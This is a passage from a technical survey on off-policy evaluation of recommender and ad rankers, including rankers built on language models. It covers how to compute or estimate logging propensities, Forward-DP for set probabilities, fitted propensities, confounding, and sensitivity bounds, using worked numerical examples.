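Suppose the new ranker keeps A and B but replaces C with a new item, D. If this doesn't affect the clicks on A and B, they will still bring in 18 euros per visit, and the new page is better only if D earns more than C's 6 euros. The log contains no information about whether it will, for the reasons in the previous section. D may also draw clicks away from A and B. Tanaka and colleagues suggest using item features to estimate the response to an item from the responses to similar ones, which again assumes that similar items get similar responses.

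Evaluation is even harder for advertising auctions with a single winner. Yeom, Shin and colleagues point out in *Breaking Determinism* that when the highest bid always wins, the losing ads have no chance of being seen. They can't collect clicks in a lower slot either, so click-based weighting has no clicks on them to use.

A platform that can randomise even slightly has better options. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation for Learning to Rank with Business Rules* describes two ways to give every item some chance of appearing in every slot, one of which is to use a ranker that samples its lists. Calculating each item's probability of appearing in each slot by simulation is slow, but *Sample-Free Almost-Exact Estimation of Plackett-Luce Propensities for Off-Policy Ranking* offers a faster numerical method for Plackett–Luce rankers.

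The other way is to keep the deterministic ranker and randomise around its output. For example, the platform can decide in advance how often each item should appear in each slot, then draw from a mixture of lists that produces exactly those frequencies, so it knows the propensities without estimating them. If 5% of lists are random, as in the four-slot example, a million visits would include about 2,500 showings of a previously unseen item in the top slot. That is enough to measure a click rate of 0.10 to within about 0.012 without any click model.

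## Where do the probabilities come from when the ranker is a sequence model or a prompted language model?

An importance weight is the target policy's probability of a logged choice divided by the logging policy's probability of the same choice. A platform that draws its lists with its own random rule can calculate both. When a sequential recommender or a language model ranks the items, the probabilities depend on what the model returns and on how the platform turns that output into a page.

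### Four ways to get a list from a model

| Interface | What the model returns | How the platform gets a list |
|---|---|---|
| SASRec with masking | One score per item | It draws items one at a time, removing each from the pool |
| Item labels | A next-token probability for each candidate's label | It draws a label, then masks it or prompts the model again |
| Pointwise relevance | A separate score for each candidate | It applies a rule of its own to the scores |
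| Written ordering | Text | It parses what the model wrote |

SASRec with masking is the simplest case. The platform scores every item once and fills the page by Plackett–Luce sampling, so an evaluator who has the scores and the temperature can calculate the probability of any ordered list. If items A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the temperature is 1, the probability of "A then B" is $0.665\times0.731=0.486$, and the probability of "B then A" is $0.245\times0.881=0.216$.

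A platform can also add each chosen item to the user's history and run SASRec again before choosing the next, as Xie and colleagues do in some of their experiments. The probability of an ordered list is still the product of the probabilities at each step, but the scores now change after each choice.

With item labels, the prompt gives each candidate a letter, and the language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the letters A, B and C get 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.1. If the platform keeps only the letters and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, the items have probabilities of 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11. If it lets the model generate freely, one answer in ten names no candidate, and the policy depends on how the platform handles those answers. For the second slot, the platform can mask the letter already chosen, which again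 gives Plackett–Luce sampling, or write a new prompt that lists the item already chosen.

Pointwise relevance scores look like probabilities, but they are not probabilities of showing anything. Suppose a model gives three candidates a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of being the user's next choice. The platform could turn these into a policy in several ways:

| Rule for the first slot | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
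|---|---|---|---|
| Divide each score by the total | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Softmax of the scores | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Softmax of the log-odds | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

All three rules put the items in the same order, but the last two give importance weights for a logged impression of item 3 that differ by a factor of about 19.

The probability of a list is hardest to compute when the model writes the ordering out as text. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, but many texts lead to the same list. For example, the model might separate the items with commas or line breaks, or begin with a polite sentence. The probability of the list is the sum of the probabilities of all these texts. A strict output format helps because it leaves few ways to write each list.

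Sampling settings are part of the policy under every interface that draws tokens from the model. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability. In an example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-p of 0.5 excludes C. At a temperature of 1, A and B then have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the tokens are item labels, C has no support, and an evaluator who used the model's original 0.3 for A would double the weight of every record of A.

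### Between the prompt and the page

A listwise reranker's output depends on the order of the candidates in the prompt, so a platform that shuffles them has a randomised policy even if the model always returns the same ranking for the same prompt. Suppose the platform picks one of 20 fixed prompt orders uniformly at random, and the model puts an item first in 14 of them. That item's propensity for the top slot is 0.7, which the platform can calculate by running all 20 prompts. If the platform instead reshuffles 25 candidates for each request, there are more than $10^{25}$ possible prompts, so it can only estimate the propensity.

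If the evaluator instead treats the logged prompt order as part of the context, the model's choice has probability one in each context, so the log has no support for any other choice.

A written ordering can also be invalid because the model leaves out a candidate, repeats one or invents a title. Suppose this happens on 4% of requests and the platform then shows a default list. If the model would write that same list on another 2% of requests, the list's propensity is 0.06, and recording 0.02 would triple its weight. If the platform instead retries until it gets a valid answer, it must divide every valid list's probability by 0.96. A similar mixture arises when another model handles some of the requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes an optional setting that sends requests declined by the safety filters to a different model.

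Many language models now reason before they answer, and developers can't switch this off for Claude Fable 5.2. The probability that such a model returns a given list is an average over all the reasoning it might produce. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the interface never returns the raw reasoning.

With an open model, the platform can record the probability of the final list given the reasoning. Dividing by this probability is valid because the reasoning then counts as part of the context, but the resulting estimate can be very noisy. Suppose a model's reasoning favours list 1 half the time and list 2 the other half, and the model then writes the favoured list with probability 0.98 and the other with probability 0.02. Each list then has an overall propensity of 0.5. If the target policy also shows each list half the time, dividing by the overall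 propensity gives every weight a value of 1. Dividing by the recorded probability gives weights of 0.51 or 25, which reduces the effective sample size by a factor of about 13.

### What hosted models reveal

A platform that runs an open model on its own servers can read every token's probability. Users of hosted models depend on the provider for these probabilities, and access has become more restricted. OpenAI's *Changelog* states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, supports neither log probabilities nor custom temperature and top-p values. *Create a model response*, the reference page for OpenAI's main API, still lists an option to return log probabilities, so access depends on the model. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message saying that reasoning models don't support log probabilities.

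Google introduced log probabilities for Gemini and then withdrew them from newer models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform in July 2025. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, later asked on Google's developer forum why they had stopped working and was told that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them. Users in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reported that the feature had stopped working from one day to the next.

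Providers have also restricted control over sampling. In July 2026 Google deprecated its temperature, top-p and top-k settings (top-k keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens). In its guide, Anthropic tells developers to omit all three for Claude Fable 5.2. The earlier Claude Fable 5 accepts only a temperature of 1 and a top-p of at least 0.99, and does not support top-k, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*. A platform therefore can't adjust how random these models are to suit its evaluation.

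Even when an interface returns log probabilities, they may be enough for a logging policy but not for a target policy. Google Cloud's interface returns them for the token the model chose and for up to 20 of the most likely alternatives. The logged item's probability under the logging policy is available because that policy chose the item. But the target policy may give the same item too low a probability for it to be among those returned. This could happen often with a pool of 200 labelled candidates.

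### Outputs vary at temperature zero

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how the same prompt can lead to different text depending on whether the server processes it alone or in a batch with other requests. This can happen even at a temperature of zero, where a model should always pick the highest-scoring token and every propensity should therefore be 1. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. On fast servers, the order depends on the batch size. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the rounding difference can change which one scores higher.

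*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed random seed does not solve this because it controls only the sampling. Sending requests one at a time may not solve it either. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies differences that arise when a server reuses stored calculations for the beginning of a prompt. This could especially affect rerankers, since their prompts usually begin with the same instructions. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), some systems do produce identical outputs every time, but this has drawbacks.

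This variation is a poor substitute for deliberate randomisation. It affects only near-ties, so most alternatives still have no support. The platform also doesn't know the probabilities, and if they depend on server load, they may differ between users who visit at different times of day.

When the model samples its answers, the same rounding differences slightly alter the probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this effect across several models and processors, and found significant variation for token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but almost none near 0 or 1. However, importance weights depend on relative errors. If rounding raises an item's score by 0.05, a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.512, an increase of 2.5%, while one of 0.0100 becomes 0.0105, an increase of 5%. Small propensities can therefore be noticeably wrong when an evaluator recomputes them later.

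A change of model matters much more. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026, and eight weeks later began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A log that covers this change contains two policies under one model name. OpenAI likewise pointed its "chat-latest" name to a new version on 7 October and again on 24 November. *Stochastic CHAOS* warns that providers may also make such changes without announcing them, and notes that OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" to help developers detect them.

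Providers eventually shut down old model versions. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Once a model is shut down, a platform that used it to produce its log will usually be unable to run the model again.

### Running the model again

If an evaluator can't see a model's probabilities, they can estimate them by running the model repeatedly on the logged context and counting how often it produces the logged choice. This works much better for the target policy than for the logging policy.

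The target's probability is in the numerator of the importance weight, so if the errors in the probability average to zero, so do the errors in the weight. Even one run of the target per record gives an unbiased estimate. In the three-item example where the log supports every item, item C has a propensity of 0.1 and a target probability of 0.6. On a record of C, one run gives a weight of $1/0.1=10$ if the target chooses C and 0 if it doesn't. The average is 6, which is the correct weight.

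The cost is extra noise, which more runs soon reduce:

| Runs of the target per record | Effective sample size from 10,000 records |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,395 |
| 10 | 2,358 |
| Exact probabilities | 2,553 |

For long lists, the target will rarely reproduce the whole logged list. But the evaluator can use the same runs to estimate how often the target puts each item in each slot, and needs nothing else from the target to compute the separate-slot and position-based weights. For the direct method, the evaluator can average the reward model's predictions over the lists the target produces.

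Clipping removes this advantage. With a cap of 5, the exact weight for C would be clipped to 5, but one run per record gives a weight of 5 60% of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3. An evaluator who wants to clip therefore needs enough runs per record to estimate each weight well before clipping it.

The logging policy's probability is in the denominator of the importance weight, so errors in estimating it don't cancel on average. Suppose the true propensity is 0.10 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15. The estimate is right on average, but its inverse is 20 or 6.7, which averages 13.3 instead of 10. If the propensity is estimated from how often 100 runs of the logging policy reproduce the logged choice, the inverse is about 12% too high on average. If none of the runs reproduces that choice, the weight is undefined.

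The evaluator can avoid this bias by running the logging policy until it makes the logged choice again and counting the runs. The expected count is exactly $1/\pi_0(a\mid x)$, so the count can replace the inverse propensity. However, the count varies widely, with a standard deviation almost as large as its mean when the propensity is small. A record whose list has a propensity of one in a million would also need a million runs on average.

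Both methods require the version of the logging policy that served the page, with the same prompt, settings and candidate pool. If that version is no longer available, the evaluator has to reconstruct the propensities from the log, which requires further assumptions. Probabilities under the target policy are easier to obtain because the platform can choose when to run that policy, but if the provider replaces the model before launch, the estimate will be for the wrong policy.

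### One set of items, several orders

A model that fills a page one item at a time gives the probability of picking those items in a particular order. If the platform then sorts them by price, users see the same page whatever order the model picked them in. The relevant action is then the set of items, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the orders that produce it.

Suppose a page contains items $a$ and $b$:

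| | Logging probability | Target probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, then $b$ | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| $b$, then $a$ | 0.12 | 0.30 | 2.5 |
| The set, in either order | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

If the order of picking does not affect users, both kinds of weight are unbiased. The set weight is the average of the two order weights, allowing for how often the logging policy produced each order. Order weights treat identical pages differently, which adds noise. Xie and colleagues show that the variance of the order weights within a set is

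$$W^2\,\chi^2,\qquad \chi^2=\sum_\sigma\frac{\pi(\sigma\mid x,S)^2}{\pi_0(\sigma\mid x,S)}-1$$

where $W$ is the set weight, $\sigma$ runs over the orders of the set $S$, and the probabilities are those of each order given that the policy picked this set. In the example, $W^2$ is 0.72 and $\chi^2$ is 1.29, so the variance is 0.93. It would be zero if both policies picked the two items in the same order equally often.

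The order weight is correct when the platform displays the items in the order the model picked them and users respond to position. Suppose the page gets an average of 0.30 clicks with $a$ first and 0.20 with $b$ first. These pages should contribute $0.10\times0.30+0.30\times0.20=0.090$ clicks per visit to the target policy's value. The set weight gives $0.85\times(0.35\times0.30+0.12\times0.20)=0.110$, which is 22% too high, because the logging policy used the better order more often than the target would.

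### Calculating the probability of a set

Adding up the orders' probabilities is easy for two items, but eight items have 40,320 orders. Xie and colleagues' Forward-DP avoids enumerating them. It requires a set-sufficient policy, one whose next choice may depend on which items it has already picked but not on the order it picked them in. SASRec with masking meets this condition because earlier picks affect later ones only by being removed from the pool.

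Let $F(S)$ be the probability that policy $\mu$ has picked exactly the items in $S$ after that many steps. Forward-DP starts with $F(\varnothing)=1$ and builds up larger sets with

$$F(S)=\sum_{a\in S}F(S\setminus\{a\})\;\mu(a\mid x,\,S\setminus\{a\})$$

Every order of $S$ has exactly one last item, so the sum covers each order once. In the two-item example, suppose the logging policy picks $a$ first with probability 0.5 and then $b$ with probability 0.7, or $b$ first with probability 0.2 and then $a$ with probability 0.6. The probability of the set is $0.5\times0.7+0.2\times0.6=0.47$. To add a third item $c$, the method multiplies 0.47 by the probability of picking $c$ next, without returning to the two separate orders, and adds the corresponding terms for the orders that end with $a$ or $b$.

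For eight items, the calculation involves 256 subsets instead of 40,320 orders. Xie and colleagues timed it on the KuaiRec video data, with pools of 15 videos:

| Items per page | Every order | Forward-DP | Approximation by random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.2 s | 0.36 s | 26.9 s |
| 6 | 1,010 s | 2.93 s | 29.6 s |
| 8 | 97,108 s | 8.94 s | 105 s |

At eight items, Forward-DP takes 9 seconds instead of 27 hours. However, the timing test used a policy with fixed scores, and an older exact method needs a similar amount of computation for such policies. Forward-DP matters more for models that rescore the remaining items after every pick.

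The calculation also takes more computation with those models. Xie and colleagues prove that an exact method using only next-item probabilities must, in the worst case, obtain them for every subset of the page's items except the full set. An eight-item page would then take 255 runs of the model. For a log of 10,000 such pages, a language model would need about 2.5 million prompts, and the evaluator needs the probabilities of both policies.

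Using the fixed-score formula to save time can cause large errors. Xie and colleagues applied it to a version of SASRec that rescores items after each pick. They summed the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities of all possible sets, and these sums averaged 0.39, 0.50 and 0.57 for pages of four, six and eight items. Half of each sum is the share of probability that the formula assigns to the wrong sets, which rises from about 20% for four items to about 29% for eight.

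In tests with 500 records, set weights made the value estimates more accurate but helped much less with choosing the best policy. For four-item pages, where the true value was 4.64, the typical error of IPS fell from 3.36 to 1.27. For eight-item pages, it fell from 12.30 to 1.75, but the true value was only 0.05, so the estimate was still far too noisy to be useful.

### When the order of earlier picks matters

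A model that takes its earlier picks as input may respond to their order. SASRec learns from ordered histories, so its next choice can change if the same picks are reordered. A language model's response can also change with the order in which the prompt lists those picks.

Xie and colleagues measured this for SASRec and for a reranker based on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model. They gave each model the same sets of already picked items in different orders and compared the resulting probabilities for the next item. Their measure, total variation distance, is the largest difference between two orders in the probability of any group of next items. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is always 0 for a set-sufficient policy.

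For each set, they recorded the largest distance between any two orders. The table gives the medians for sets that the logging policy had picked:

| Items already picked | SASRec | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

These figures compare the two most different orders. The average distance between pairs of orders after seven picks was lower, with medians of 0.17 for SASRec and 0.11 for Qwen2.5-3B. For randomly chosen sets of seven, the median largest distance was 0.28 for SASRec and 0.16 for Qwen2.5-3B. A check on random sets would therefore understate the problem in a real log, where high-scoring items tend to appear together.

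Neither model was set-sufficient as it stood. Xie and colleagues bound the resulting error in a set's probability, but the bound is too loose to be useful at these distances. They instead make the models set-sufficient by always presenting the picked items in one fixed (canonical) order. For example, the platform could sort the items by catalogue number before each new prompt, so that "$a$, then $b$" and "$b$, then $a$" produce the same input.

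This changes the policy. Suppose the original model picks $c$ with probability 0.5 after "$a$, then $b$" and 0.2 after "$b$, then $a$". With the two-item probabilities from before, it picks $a$ and $b$ in either order and then $c$ with probability $0.35\times0.5+0.12\times0.2=0.199$. If the canonical order is $a$, $b$, the probability becomes $0.47\times0.5=0.235$. The new policy may perform better or worse than the original because it no longer uses the order of the earlier picks.

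For a target policy, presenting the picks in canonical order is a design choice, and the evaluation is valid if the platform also uses that order after launch. For a logging policy, the platform must have made that choice before collecting the data. If the old system presented the picks in their original order, Forward-DP with a canonical order would calculate the propensities of a policy that never ran. An evaluator who has the picking order and the probability of each step can still use order weights, which do not require set-sufficiency. To get set weights for such a log, the evaluator would have to sum the probabilities of all possible orders or estimate that sum by sampling, and for the logging policy the sampling error would again be in the denominator.

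## What can be estimated when the logging probabilities were not recorded?

Many logs contain no propensities. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) explain in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* that technology firms do not routinely record them. Calculating them takes a lot of computation when the catalogue is large, and many systems draw an item at random without computing its probability. The evaluator then has to rely on the other data the platform kept.

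### Levels of access

| What the evaluator has | What it allows | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of every option | IPS, weights for slots and sets, and a check of support in every context | A platform that samples from scores and keeps them |
| The probability of the option shown | IPS and doubly robust estimates, but only an overall check of support | A platform that explores on purpose, and anyone it shares the log with |
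| An old ranker that still runs | Noisy estimates of either kind of probability | A platform that archives its models, prompts and candidate pools |
| Impressions and responses alone | Fitted propensities or a reward model, under assumptions the log cannot confirm | Many platforms, and most outside researchers and auditors |

IPS needs the old ranker's probability only for the item the platform showed, because the items it did not show on that visit do not appear in the formula.

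Checking support takes more than the probability of the item shown. Suppose the log shows that the old ranker chose item A with probability 0.6. The other 0.4 may have been split between B and C, or B may have had all of it, and the record would look the same. If the new ranker would show C to this user, the evaluator can't tell whether the log supports that choice. The average importance weight can be used to estimate how often the new ranker would make unsupported choices overall, but not for which users or items. Similarly, the probability of a whole list isn't enough to compute a separate weight for each slot, which requires the total probability of every list with the same item in that slot.

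Outside researchers usually have only impressions. Large firms run thousands of randomised experiments a year, but Athey and colleagues note that academic researchers rarely get the data. Public datasets with randomised exposure are the exception. An auditor who collects pages from volunteers doesn't see the candidate pools. An auditor can also estimate how often each item appears by opening the same page many times from a test account, but that account has no real history or responses.

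Athey and colleagues propose that platforms log one item that the system could have shown but didn't, and how likely that item was relative to the one shown, which is easier to record than a full propensity. Suppose a ranker's last step draws at random between two finalists. On 1,000 visits, the finalists are a podcast, drawn with probability 0.8, and a playlist, drawn with probability 0.2. The page shows the podcast 800 times and gets 160 plays, and shows the playlist 200 times and gets 50. The playlist's play rate is higher by $0.25-0.20=0.05$. This comparison is fair even if the log omits why the ranker shortlisted these two items for these users, because the last draw was random. But it covers only users for whom both items were finalists, so it cannot give the value of a ranker that would show playlists to everybody.

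For language models, Athey and colleagues suggest calling the model twice on a sample of requests and keeping both answers. If the two answers are independent draws and the user sees the first, each had an equal chance of being the one shown. The method works even with a hosted model that returns no log probabilities.

Rerunning a model is easier when the evaluator needs the probability of a feature of the list, such as a podcast in first place, instead of the probability of the exact list. If the model puts a podcast first 70% of the time, 50 runs will estimate that figure with a typical error of 6.5 percentage points. Providers keep many old versions of their language models available for a time, which Athey and colleagues say is uncommon for recommenders. The platform must still have saved the original context and query.

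### What a wrong propensity does to the estimate

Suppose the evaluator uses $q(a\mid x)$ when the true propensity is $\pi_0(a\mid x)$. The average IPS estimate is then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{q(a\mid x)}\,r(x,a)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,r(x,a)\times\frac{\pi_0(a\mid x)}{q(a\mid x)}\Big]$$

Without the last factor, the right-hand side would be the policy value. Using the wrong logging probabilities therefore multiplies each action's contribution by its true probability divided by its assumed one. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) obtain the same result in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* by treating IPS as a doubly robust estimator whose reward model always predicts zero.

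For example, suppose that over 100,000 logged visits the old ranker showed an item with probability 0.01, so the item appeared about 1,000 times and got 200 clicks. The new ranker would show it half the time. With the right propensity, each click has a weight of 50, and the item contributes 0.10 clicks per visit to the estimate. If the log records 0.02 instead of 0.01, the weight is 25 and the contribution falls to 0.05.

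An analyst cannot detect the mistake from the standard error, which falls from 0.0071 to 0.0035 because the weights are smaller. The 95% interval for the item's contribution is therefore about 0.05 ± 0.007, far from 0.10.

Errors in the propensities multiply when the weight is a product over the items in a list or the steps of a session. If every propensity is 90% of its true value, the weight is 52% too high after four steps and 187% too high after ten. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) proves that the bias can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when each step's relative error is small.

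### Fitting propensities from the log

An evaluator who has only impressions can estimate propensities by predicting the old ranker's choices. If all users are alike, the evaluator can count how often each item appeared, so an item shown on 1,050 of 10,000 visits gets a fitted propensity of 0.105. When each user has a different history, the evaluator instead trains a model to maximize the probability of the logged choices.

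In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) estimate the logging policy from Yambda-5B, a public log of music listening. Their model reads a user's past tracks, likes and listening times. It then scores each track in the catalogue as a candidate for the platform's next recommendation, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The training loss includes only tracks that the platform recommended, because users found the others themselves. Matveev and colleagues state that this estimate introduces bias.

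Platforms also estimate missing logging probabilities from their own data. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), YouTube could not log its old policy's probabilities because some of the systems that chose videos were deterministic or outside its control. It added a second output to its recommendation model to estimate them.

A softmax gives every item a positive probability, so propensities fitted with one can't be used to detect a lack of support. Even a track that the old system could not have recommended gets a small probability. If the old system was deterministic, the spread of the fitted probabilities reflects the model's uncertainty about the system, not randomness in the system.

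A poor fit can also go unnoticed. If the new policy is an exact copy of the fitted model, every importance weight is 1 and IPS returns the average reward in the log. That is the value of the real old policy, and the copy's value might be much higher or lower. Matveev and colleagues start training their new policy from the fitted model, so the risk is greatest early in training, while the two are still similar.

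### Why fitted propensities can beat true ones

When the fitted model is right, it can give a more precise estimate than the true propensities. In the three-item example with full support, IPS gave 0.259 instead of 0.25 on a log that happened to contain 1,050 showings of item C instead of 1,000. With the fitted propensity of 0.105, the extra showings cancel. In general, if $n(a)$ is the number of times item $a$ appeared and $\bar r(a)$ is its average reward,

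$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi(a_i)}{n(a_i)/n}\,r_i=\sum_a\pi(a)\,\bar r(a)$$

This is the direct method with a separate click rate for each item, whose standard error was 0.0090 compared with 0.0104 for IPS.

Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, show that, more generally, fitting the propensities turns IPS into a doubly robust estimator without the evaluator adding a reward model. They also prove that fitting the propensities separately for each context can help even if the old ranker ignored the context. For example, a ranker that chooses at random may happen to show C to an unusually large share of the keen users, and propensities fitted by type of user correct for this.

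Fitting the propensities, however, biases the estimate in small logs. About 12% of 20-visit logs never show C, and the fitted estimate then counts its clicks as zero, so the average estimate is 0.228 instead of 0.25. IPS with true propensities doesn't have this bias because logs with more showings of C than expected offset those with none.

Even a large log can contain too little data about each context to estimate propensities when contexts are detailed. If every user's history is unique, counting gives each logged item a useless propensity of 1, since it is the only item shown in that context. A model that is too flexible also produces estimates close to 1. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, recommend using separate validation data to choose the model, but their experiments suggest that the model with the best validation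 score may not give the most accurate estimate of the policy value.

They also found that the evaluator should fit the propensities on the same records used for the estimate. A model fitted on other records doesn't capture the chance variation in these records. This conflicts with the usual advice for the doubly robust estimator, which is to fit its models on separate records so that the bias formula holds.

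All these gains require a model that can represent the old policy. Under this condition, Hanna and colleagues' estimate approaches the true value as the log grows. In a recommender, the model must have access to everything that influenced both what the platform showed and how users responded.

### When the log leaves out a cause

Jeunen and London study what happens when that condition fails. Their simulation has two items, one with general appeal and one that only a minority likes. The old ranker knows which type each user is, but the log does not record it. They varied the size of the minority and how often the ranker gave users the wrong item. One setting of their design is:

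| Type of user | Share of users | Reward from niche item | Reward from general item | Chance that the old ranker shows the niche item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 25% | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Everyone else | 75% | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The policy "always show the niche item" is worth 0.25, and "always show the general item" is worth 0.70. The old ranker shows the niche item on $0.25\times0.9+0.75\times0.1=0.30$ of visits, so the item's fitted propensity is 0.30. Rewarded showings of the niche item make up 0.225 of visits, so IPS estimates the niche-item policy's value as $0.225/0.30=0.75$. This is 0.50 too high, and it ranks the niche-item policy above the general-item policy.

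Jeunen and London used two million records, and more data would not help because the error comes from which kind of user saw the niche item. In this setting, IPS ranks the policies correctly only if the old ranker gives each type of user the wrong item more than 12.5% of the time. The bias disappears only if that ranker chooses items at random.

The usual diagnostics do not detect the problem. Some compare the propensities with how often each item appeared, but here the evaluator calculated the propensities from those same frequencies, so they match. Others check whether the importance weights average 1. For the niche policy, 30% of records have a weight of $1/0.30$ and the rest have a weight of zero, so the average is exactly 1. Jeunen and London prove that the average is 1 for every target policy. Self-normalisation divides by this average, so it changes nothing. A reward model fitted without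 the user's type also predicts 0.75 for the niche item, so the doubly robust estimator does not correct the error either.

Recorded propensities would have solved the problem, even without the user's type in the log. Each rewarded showing of the niche item would have a propensity of 0.9, so the estimate would be $0.225/0.9=0.25$, which is correct. This is a strong reason to log propensities rather than fit them later, because a recorded propensity accounts for every input the ranker used, including those the log omits.

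*Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) describes how ordinary engineering creates confounding even when a platform knows everything its ranker used. For example, a team might add a feature to its ranker, then remove it because the gain is too small to justify keeping it. The next click model does not use the feature but is trained on a log in which the feature influenced what users saw. In the paper's simulation, the click rate fell on the day the team deployed this model, then recovered once the training data no longer came from the ranker that used the feature.

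An A/B test can prolong the problem if one ranker uses the feature, the other does not, and both learn from the combined log. The ranker without the feature then stays biased until the test ends. Training each ranker only on its own traffic fixes this but leaves less data for each. Merkov and colleagues also describe companies where one team predicts clicks and another predicts sales, each with its own features, so each model omits causes the other includes.

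Their analysis concerns training click models, but it applies equally to a reward model or a set of fitted propensities used for evaluation. It also shows that omitting a feature causes no bias if the feature affects clicks but never influenced what the platform showed.

### How wrong would the fitted propensities have to be?

The evaluator cannot use the log to rule out an unrecorded cause, but can ask how strong that cause would have to be to change the decision. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as sensitivity analysis, in which the evaluator sets a limit on the cause's influence and calculates the range of policy values consistent with that limit.

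In Jeunen and London's example, suppose each user's true propensity for the niche item is within a factor of 1.5 of the fitted 0.30, or between 0.20 and 0.45. The weights for its showings then lie between 2.2 and 5, and the average weight over all visits must still be 1. The niche policy's value is 0.63 if the unrewarded showings get the largest possible weight, and 0.83 if they get the smallest. The estimate for the general item is 0.70, so even a missing cause with a modest effect could reverse the order of the two items. With a factor of 3, the range is 0.25 to 0.92, and the true value is at the bottom of it.

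*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) develops bounds of this kind that are as narrow as the assumed limit allows. The limit must come from knowledge of how the old system worked. No one can confirm from a log that it is large enough, and the same is true of the smoothness constant $L$ in Khan and colleagues' bounds.

### Borrowing probabilities from other auctions

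For ad auctions, where losing ads have a propensity of zero, Yeom and colleagues at NAVER approximate propensities using the highest rival score, which varies between auctions. They divide the range of scores into narrow bands and estimate how often the highest rival score falls into each. An ad's approximate propensity is the probability that the highest rival score falls in the ad's own band, given that it doesn't fall in a lower one. The importance weight is the approximate propensity under the new model's score for the ad, divided by the approximate propensity under the old model's score.

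Yeom and colleagues cap the largest 1% of weights and self-normalise. In a simulation, the error in the estimated change in click rate was 4.9 with this method, compared with 20.4 for self-normalised IPS and 355.5 for plain IPS. The method also predicted the direction of every change correctly, but all six new policies were better than the old one, so a method that always predicted an improvement would have got every direction right too.

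The live evidence comes from a two-week A/B test of two click models. The daily estimates had the right direction on 13 of the 14 days, compared with 11 for a simpler model of rival scores. The two methods' errors were almost the same size. Since all 14 days compare the same two models, they are weak evidence of how the method would do with others.

Rival scores vary with the user, page and advertiser, but the estimated distribution ignores most of those features. The weights are valid only if the ignored features are unrelated to how people respond to the ad. If rivals bid more for users who are ready to buy, the method omits a cause of both the rival scores and the response, as in Jeunen and London's example.

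### Meta's alternative

Malmir and colleagues, at Meta, start from a harder case, an ad system in which several ranking models, an auction, audience targeting, cached results and business rules together decide which ad a user sees. The ranking models choose deterministically, and Meta changes them over time, so the log mixes several policies. Even if Meta recorded the probability that the ranker chose an ad, an evaluator could not use it to work out the probability that the user saw that ad, because the log does not record the steps after the ranker.

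Their method is a version of the direct method. The evaluator replays past requests through each candidate ranker, notes which ad it would have chosen, and averages a reward model's predictions for those choices. As with any direct method, the reward model may be least accurate for the ads that only a new ranker would choose.

To correct this, Malmir and colleagues give more weight in training to logged impressions (pairs of a user and an ad) that the candidates would often produce. They estimate the weights with a classifier, trained on equal numbers of impressions from the log and from each candidate's replay to predict which policy each one came from. If an accurate classifier gives an impression a probability $c_j$ of coming from policy $j$ and $c_0$ of coming from the old system, then policy $j$ produces such impressions $c_j/c_0$ times as often as the old system. For example, suppose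 travel ads shown to students make up 2% of the log, 6% of the first candidate's choices and 4% of the second's. An accurate classifier would give these impressions probabilities of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The ratios to the old system are then 3 and 2, which average to a training weight of 2.5.

All candidates share one reward model, trained with these average weights. The evaluator can also use each candidate's own ratios as importance weights, either in IPS or in the doubly robust correction. Because every policy faces the same requests, the ratio compares how often the new ranker would choose an ad for a given kind of user with how often the whole old system showed it. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to model each step of the pipeline, but the ratios are still a form of fitted propensity. If the classifier and the reward model lack a feature that influenced both exposure and clicks, the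 estimates are biased in the same way as before.

### The error bound and cold-start mass

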